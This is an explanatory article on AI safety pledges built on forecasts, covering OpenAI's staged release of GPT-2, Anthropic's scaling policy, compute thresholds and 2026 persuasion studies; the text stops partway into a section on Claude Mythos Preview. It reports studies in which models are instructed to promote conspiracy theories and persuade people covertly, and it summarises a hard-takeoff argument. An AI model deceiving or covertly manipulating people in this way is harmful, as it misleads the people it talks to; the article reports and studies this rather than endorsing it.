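# AI safety pledges that rested on mistaken forecasts

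## What it means for a safety pledge to rest on a forecast

In artificial intelligence (AI), a safety pledge is a public commitment to limit one's own future actions in order to prevent harm. In September 2023, for instance, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to stop making its models more capable whenever its safety measures fell behind them. The term is also used more loosely for legal rules, and for demands that one group makes of another, when these serve the same purpose.

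Many of these pledges concern dangers that do not exist yet, so their writers have to make predictions. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its policy, described the task as handling risks "not present at the time the policy is written" that could emerge quickly. A premise forecast is a prediction that must come roughly true for the pledge's stated reason to hold. A company that refuses on moral grounds to build weapons needs no such forecast. But when a company withholds a program because it expects swindlers to use it, its stated reason no longer holds if swindlers turn out to have no interest in the program.

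A pledge also needs a trigger, the event or measurement that makes it take effect or end. The trigger may be a date or a test result, and often it is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters, as exam marks stand in for learning. In an if-then commitment, the maker promises that if a model shows a certain capability, work will continue only if a certain safeguard is in place. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on this pattern.

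### The technology in brief

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, explains that the company trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, only to predict each word from the words before it. Training adjusted GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights, the numbers that determine which word comes out.

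A model has open weights when its developer posts the file of weights so that anyone can download it and run the model. In an executive order (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden cited this practice's substantial benefits to innovation and the risk that users remove a model's safeguards. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can later withdraw that access, but a developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies people have made. The decision to publish therefore depends heavily on a guess about what people will do with the weights.

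Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. Biden's order set one reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a model and another at 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a model.

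Regulators became interested in this number because more training compute generally yields a more capable model. Technical measures of error improve smoothly as compute increases, while practical abilities improve less evenly. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal or voluntary duties apply. It works only as long as compute remains a fair proxy for dangerous capability. Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken that link because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability.

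A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. California's law SB 53 instead uses a fixed threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

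### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a village council announces in April that nobody may water a garden once the reservoir gauge drops below two metres, and that the ban will lapse on 30 September. The council explains that it expects a drought. That reason includes at least six predictions, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

The council may be wrong about what will happen, if the summer is wet and the taps run dry anyway because a water main bursts. It may be right about the drought but wrong about when, if the dry weather sets in during October, just after the ban has lapsed. Or it may be wrong about severity, if the drought arrives on time but the reservoir loses only a tenth of its water and no household notices.

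Other mistakes concern people. The council expected gardeners to drain the reservoir, but a new golf course drains it instead, so the council was wrong about who would use up the water. It also misjudged how others would respond to the ban. It expected the next village, which draws on the same reservoir, to copy the ban, but the neighbours notice that there is more water available and fill their paddling pools.

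Finally, the meaning of a gauge reading can change. Silt builds up on the reservoir floor over the years, so a reading of two metres comes to mean much less water than it did when the council chose that figure. The ban then starts too late, even though every reading is accurate.

Real pledges can also rest on forecasts that are partly right and partly wrong. Anthropic (2023) expected its stricter safeguards to become a binding constraint "in the next year or two", which was about right, since the company switched them on in May 2025, twenty months later. It had also hoped that governments would join in as the dangers became plain, but by its own account they moved slowly.

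The direction of an error also matters. If a danger comes later than predicted, the maker of the pledge has taken on a burden early, perhaps for nothing. If it comes sooner, people go unprotected. The choice of trigger determines which errors do the most damage. A ban with fixed dates depends on predicting the timing correctly, while a ban triggered by a measurement depends on that measurement instead. Lawmakers sometimes acknowledge a weakness of this kind in the law itself. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature expressed doubt about who will pose the danger, conceding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

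### False forecast, bad decision, broken pledge

Critics of a pledge often conflate three claims: that its forecast was false, that making it was a bad decision, and that its maker broke it. Each requires different evidence. To show that the forecast was false, one compares it with later events. To show that the decision was bad, one looks at what the maker knew and what else the maker could have done at the time (an ex ante judgement), not at how things turned out (an ex post judgement). To show that the maker broke the pledge, one compares its wording with the maker's conduct, regardless of whether the forecast was accurate or the promise was wise.

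The village can supply a case in which each claim holds alone.

| What happened | Forecast false | Bad decision | Pledge broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council had strong evidence of a coming drought and the ban cost little. Everyone was ready to keep it. It rained all summer. | Yes | No | No |
| The drought came and everyone kept the ban, but the council had known all along that gardens take one per cent of the water. | No | Yes | No |
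| The drought came and the ban saved a good deal of water, but the council went on watering its own bowling green. | No | No | Yes |

There is a small real example of the last row. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. This broke the letter of its own rule, but the breach did not depend on a mistaken prediction about AI. Withdrawing a pledge before its trigger occurs is harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on whether the maker had reserved the right to change it.

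Forecasts that state a chance are also hard to judge, because a single outcome cannot prove them false. If the council had put the chance of drought at one in three, a wet summer would not have shown that it was wrong. AI safety pledges often rest on forecasts of this kind. OpenAI wrote in 2019 of its "concerns about malicious applications", and Anthropic wrote in 2023 of "a real risk" that the next generation of models would need stricter handling. A single outcome can only give some reason to think that the developer set the chance too high or too low.

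### How well the word "pledge" fits each case

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, calling this an experiment and admitting that it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to review the decision, but not to withhold the model for any length of time: "We will further publicly discuss this strategy in six months." Three months later it added a plan for staged release, publishing smaller versions before larger ones and allowing time for assessment in between. OpenAI kept to that plan to the end, even after others had released larger models, so the plan came to work much like a pledge.

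*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, made a demand of others. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, but signing the letter did not bind the signatories to anything. One can therefore call its premises false or its demand unwise, but a laboratory that carried on training broke no pledge.

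Compute thresholds are laws, which limit the conduct of people other than those who write them. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models fell under the reporting duty and to update the definition regularly, with 10²⁶ operations as the interim figure. The European threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the passage of the AI Act on the most powerful general-purpose models, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. A company can violate such a rule, but a government does not violate it by repealing it, though it may have concluded that the rule's premises were wrong.

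Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits the word "pledge" best, because the company wrote the rule to bind itself. In the 2023 text, Anthropic used the phrase "public commitment" and promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it singled out the pause as perhaps the most notable element. Its launch announcement used softer language, saying that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause and describing the commitments as a "current best guess". The board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who oversee the company's mission.

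Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, a written condition under which the company could stop keeping its pledge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the first version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second had a broader one, which applied if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent safeguards. In their view, this made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many readers had taken the pause to be binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

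Two further cases are mainly for comparison. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work, which is closer to a statement of intent than a rule. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview why it would not make the model generally available, and said the decision did not stem from its scaling policy. It was a decision about one model, like OpenAI's in 2019.

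### The cases by date

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce a non-profit that will encourage its researchers to publish, as Fortune (2015) reports the same day.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- May 2019: OpenAI adopts staged release and publishes a version with 345 million parameters.
- August 2019: OpenAI publishes its six-month review.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 model.
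- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 19 September 2023: The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- 30 October 2023: Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
- 13 June 2024: The European Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act, with its threshold of 10²⁵.
- 15 October 2024: The second version of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
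- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs California's SB 53.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its policy, without the pause commitment.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to a small group of partners.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
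- 27 July 2026: The consolidated text of the AI Act, as amended, still contains the threshold of 10²⁵.

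## Errors of timing and scale in the withholding of GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model rested on three forecasts: that the model would make deceptive text much cheaper to produce, that withholding it would delay others from publishing something similar, and that people would use the delay to prepare. OpenAI never set the argument out in these steps, but all three forecasts appear in its February 2019 announcement.

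OpenAI wrote that advances in synthetic text, images and sound were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". It listed four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: to "generate misleading news articles", to "impersonate others online", to "automate the production of abusive or faked content to post on social media", or to mass-produce "spam/phishing content". The evidence behind this list was mostly a set of hand-picked samples. The model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review by star rating and product category.

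OpenAI made only a modest claim about how much withholding GPT-2 would delay others. It knew that some researchers had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped to limit "the initial set of organizations" that might do so, and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It therefore published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment" and said it would discuss it again in six months.

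OpenAI had little evidence for any particular length of delay. Its final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), acknowledged that before the announcement the company had been unsure whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

### Critics and defenders in 2019

Outsiders could make a fair estimate of the delay from public information. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, worked out what a copy would cost in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from GPT-2's predecessor, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed that eighty processors would need a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps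 double that once trial and error was included. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. He guessed that a successful copy was at least a couple of months away.

Howard welcomed the extra time but worried about who would benefit from it. He expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign power trying to swing an election, and a cost of $100,000 would matter far less to a government than to small organisations, including those that might build defences. He was sure that some people would use the model maliciously, but he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

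Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, disputed the idea that secrecy protects people from deception in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but people who know how easily a photograph can be doctored are harder to fool. He therefore thought OpenAI should have made the model's abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang also thought those abilities were overrated. In OpenAI's showpiece story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible for a dangerous enough deceptive tool, if OpenAI committed to a release date.

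Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision to withhold GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, the manufacture of fake public support. Fake comments in favour of ending the US net neutrality rules had been easy to spot because they all followed nearly the same template, whereas GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Zelikman predicted that a copy of the model would probably be online "within a few months". He valued the decision largely as practice, since it made researchers argue about publication while the stakes were still low, a benefit that would remain even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

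The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised how it had done so. OpenAI had given a few journalists access before publication, but not academics, and had published a bullet-point list of risks rather than the rigorous assessment EFF wanted. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher publishes a flaw only after the vendor has repaired it. No vendor can repair convincing fake text, so EFF did not expect the danger to be smaller after any period of secrecy. OpenAI's argument was open to this objection because the company wanted to give people time to prepare but had not said what preparation would involve.

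Opinion divided roughly by profession. According to CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on technology and security, many machine-learning researchers saw the withholding as a bid for media attention and a blow to academic openness, which OpenAI's founders had encouraged in 2015. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even for a model that was not especially risky.

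### Nine months of staged release

When OpenAI adopted staged release in May 2019, it also began sharing the two largest of GPT-2's four versions with selected partners. By August it had four partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

| Public release | Weights as first stated | Weights as corrected |
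|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion |

Accounts from 2019 give different sizes for the GPT-2 models because OpenAI initially miscounted their parameters, or weights. OpenAI explained in the notes accompanying its code that its "original parameter counts were wrong due to an error". The models did not change, so "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model.

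In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily users could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others were likely to publish, and what misuse it had seen. It set no threshold for any of them. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it said it planned to publish the full model in a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new release changed its mind. Neither did, and it released the full model in November.

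### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, a person chose the most readable of the model's outputs, as an editor working for a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles.

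A second study, dated October 2019, no longer used an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions, all from the opening sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the top two was too small to rule out chance.

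OpenAI treated that small last step as a reason to publish the full model. The same results are less reassuring about the previous release, because most of the gain in credibility came between 355 and 774 million weights, and by October the 774-million version had been public for two months. The study also used a single news event and gave every participant a machine-written story, so it had no scores for a genuine article to compare with. Still, it supports the first half of OpenAI's worry. Some readers complained that a story made no sense (one had the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars"), and a number suspected fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written it.

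At Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned four copies on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writings. They then gave each copy the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of each answer back in three times, and collected about fifty texts per ideology. Counts of distinctive words and an automatic sorting by topic both largely separated the texts by ideology. Some texts were inconsistent, including a white supremacist one that called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The experiment showed that trained researchers could produce such propaganda. It did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone, or whether any extremist group wanted them.

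OpenAI itself trained RoBERTa, an existing language model not designed to generate text, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. On equal numbers of each, the detector was right about 95% of the time for text from the full model. At that accuracy, most of the posts it flags could be false alarms on a website where people write nearly everything. Suppose a machine wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a forum, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 950 of the machine's posts but also flag 4,950 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and in November it advised against relying on the detector alone. Accuracy also fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words, and many social media posts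 are shorter than that.

OpenAI's staff also looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had declined by mid-May, and they attributed it to the press coverage. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the staff found no sign that anyone had begun writing the necessary code. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues conceded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", in effect admitting that the forecast had been wrong about timing.

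OpenAI cautioned that monitoring public discussions could not detect states or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The full model was not public for almost the whole period, so the lack of incidents is stronger evidence about the smaller versions than about the full model, which had worried OpenAI most.

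### How quickly others caught up

OpenAI's expectation of a delay was first tested in May 2019, when Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues presented GROVER in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. The largest GROVER model matched GPT-2 in design and size, but the team trained it on news articles to write a whole story from a headline, a date and the name of a website. Training took two weeks and cost about $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after GROVER had rewritten it. Zellers and colleagues shared the largest model with other researchers before publishing it.

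Soon afterwards Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. Google had lent him the processors for free, and he had spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money and about 200 hours. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. His model was also much worse than he had believed. On three standard tests of word prediction, where lower scores are better, his *Addendum* reported 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 for his model, compared with 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2. Leahy had matched OpenAI's hardware, but small differences in how he set up the training had made his model perform worse.

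The first full-size copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download appeared in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had adapted GROVER's code and trained a 1.5-billion-weight model using about $50,000 worth of computing donated by Google. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. The students also had to recreate OpenAI's unpublished training data, and they published their version. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes how the dataset drew new interest once chatbots became popular.

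The delay therefore came to about six months. Howard's guess of at least two months and Zelikman's of a few were both sound, and OpenAI roughly succeeded in limiting the first set of publishers, as it had hoped. Some of the delay came from goodwill. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language tools, also held back a large model, and the start-up AI21 released only a version as big as those already public. But this restraint needed everyone's cooperation, and it ended when two students disagreed with it.

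OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Its reason had shifted from preventing misuse to setting a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, had already made that case to MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that if researchers one day build much more powerful systems, they will need past examples of how to handle them, and someone has to create those examples. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

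The replicators also argued that secrecy harmed the defence against generated text. Zellers and colleagues had found that GROVER detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best rival detectors, and concluded that the public needed access to strong text generators to catch their output. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, said the same of GPT-2. OpenAI later found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did, which contradicts part of this argument. The detector still needed many samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, but OpenAI had published about 250,000 from each version in May, so defenders could do much of their work without the model. OpenAI nevertheless gave easier detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November.

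People used the nine months to prepare. Researchers compared detectors, OpenAI drafted a standard agreement for sharing models, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, began work on publication norms. One team built a tool that highlights improbable words, which helped untrained readers classify 72% of texts correctly, up from 54%. None of this produced a dependable way to filter machine-written text. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to keep relying largely on metadata, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an address.

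### Clark's verdict in 2024

Clark had co-written the original announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Five years after the announcement, he concluded in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI had named the right misuses but been wrong about their timing and severity. "Everything we listed here happened", he wrote, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The damage had also so far seemed smaller than he and his colleagues expected. Their list had left out what was probably the most disruptive use of language models, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

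He attributed part of the error to the authors' surroundings. They had asked themselves "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but hardly any organisation, even among intelligence agencies, had OpenAI's skills and resources. Misuse grew once ordinary people could operate the models through simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy public tool for generating text would be a substantial threat, but said they could not predict when it would appear.

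Clark also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments. It had tested how believable synthetic news was, and that study had helped ground the debate in evidence. But it had offered no experiment on impersonation, so outsiders could not judge its claim about that.

Clark's most contested point is that withholding the model backfired. He suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because people saw OpenAI break with a norm and wanted to prove it wrong. He named GROVER, OpenGPT-2 and Salesforce's CTRL as examples. The replicators' accounts only partly support him. The Brown students subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too" and set out to disprove OpenAI's assumption that copying was hard. CSET described Leahy's plan to publish as deliberate defiance. But Zellers and colleagues thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to the problem, and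 built GROVER to study defences against fake news.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reasoned along similar lines. In an October 2022 email to the board, made public through the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Altman proposed giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. He thought that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He was thinking of competitors and their funding, and he offered no data, so the email is only weak evidence for Clark's suspicion.

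Finally, Clark cited a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024, thanks to better chips and methods. Even after doubling both figures to be cautious, he found that the cost had fallen more than a hundredfold in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper that quickly. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported a recipe for retraining the smallest version from scratch, which allows a rough check on Clark's figure. The full model has about twelve and a half times as many weights, so training it on the same amount of text would cost about $250. The fall in price is a strong argument against trying to suppress a model permanently, but it matters less for a nine-month delay, during which the price can have changed only a little.

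This experience led Clark to prefer a few measures that would be useful in any future over bold ones designed for a particular forecast, especially since governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He now had doubts about licences for AI developers, restrictions on open models and a worldwide halt to development. The only proposal from the 2019 announcement that he still backed with confidence was for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. But he conceded that strict regulation might prove necessary if the technology kept advancing as he expected.

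### The misuse forecast in 2026

The models of 2026 have the persuasive power that OpenAI only imagined for GPT-2. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

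Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the quantity of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In 2019 OpenAI had likewise worried more about the volume of machine-written text than its quality, although it was thinking of large numbers of posts rather than long replies in one conversation. Clark (2026) reported the result in *Import AI 462* and wrote that society would have to choose what to do with the technology.

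Other experiments have had similar results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in surveys of 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Models can also persuade without telling the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed either to promote it or to refute it. Belief rose substantially when the model promoted the theory and fell substantially when it refuted it. Some of their findings are reassuring. A later correction reversed the rise in belief, an instruction to state only accurate information made the promotion far less effective, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to take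 part. Hearing the case for a conspiracy also hardly affected what participants wrote in mock social media posts.

In all these studies, people had agreed to sit through a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Because an influence campaign cannot force people into such a conversation, Velez et al. think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

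Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reached a similar view by different reasoning. He argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he found no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argued that the ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. But the difficulty that OpenAI's monitors had in 2019 remains, because the most capable operators have good reason to hide what they do.

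Clark said the forecast was right about the misuses but wrong about when they would happen and how bad they would be. Seven years after the announcement, that description holds up fairly well for political deception. Spam and phishing are harder to judge from these experiments, which measure the average change in a group's opinions. A fraudster who sends a million messages can profit from a handful of replies, so a small average effect would not mean the harm was small.

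## Two comparison cases, OpenAI's promise of openness and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI expected harm from GPT-2 sooner than it came, and its evidence was little more than some samples and a list of imagined misuses. Two other cases suggest that failed forecasts in AI safety don't always exaggerate the danger, and that companies don't always withhold models on such thin evidence. OpenAI's founders may have underestimated a danger when they earlier promised to share their work, and Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview extensively before deciding to restrict it in April 2026.

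### Openness as a safety measure

When it launched, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. The founders saw this partly as a safety measure. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold the power alone. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him from an interview published at the launch.

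In an interview, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would also be empowering villains. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the rest. He expected many AI systems to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about a single system vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or fell into the wrong hands.

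This argument assumes that many people will have comparable systems at about the same time, and that those systems will do what their owners want. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked both assumptions six days after the launch in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which quotes the Levy interview. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his methods while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on, so openness lets the most careless developer determine how soon the AI is used.

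Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks, leaving no time for rival systems to balance one another. He also thought the founders had overrated the danger of monopoly, since Microsoft had once seemed likely to dominate computing but competitors had overtaken it.

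### From "less open" to "we were wrong"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Alexander's article to Musk on 2 January 2016 and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The same day Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the article's argument for Musk and largely accepted its conclusion. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the emails, which became public through the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit.

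Three weeks after the launch, the founders privately expected to share less later, and Sutskever's reason for sharing in the meantime was unrelated to safety. In public, Altman had been much less guarded, telling Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." The launch announcement was worded too loosely for OpenAI to violate it, but readers of the interview had reason to expect more sharing than the announcement promised.

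In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) later cited Sutskever's email as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing human-level AI. In the reply's main text, the quotation ends just before the remark about recruitment.

The reversal became obvious in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or how much computing power it had used. The technical report gave both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said open-sourcing AI was a bad idea if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. But he also said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*).

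A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever still called preventing concentrated power the main argument for openness. He thought open-sourcing weaker models was great, but that it would become obviously irresponsible beyond some level of capability, which models had not yet reached. His example of a model at that level was a system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians.

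When Sutskever said "wrong", he was therefore describing a changed prediction more than an observed failure. Nobody had built very powerful AI by 2023, so no event had shown that wide access to it was more dangerous than a monopoly. Progress had also been gradual enough for several companies to stay close to one another, which is nearer to what Altman had imagined than to Alexander's hard takeoff. If Sutskever's later view is right, the founders had underestimated the danger of sharing. But his admission is weaker evidence because OpenAI had commercial reasons for secrecy by then.

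OpenAI's forecast of its costs did clearly fail. Its founders announced $1 billion in funding commitments in 2015 and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The launch announcement described the research as "free from financial obligations". By OpenAI's account, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and by the end of that year it had decided to create a for-profit company. The mistake about cost probably did more to end the openness than any new evidence about danger, because it left OpenAI dependent on investors and in competition with other sellers.

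### What Anthropic measured before restricting Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted access mainly because the model could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Defenders need the ability to find flaws so they can repair their programs, but criminals could use both abilities.

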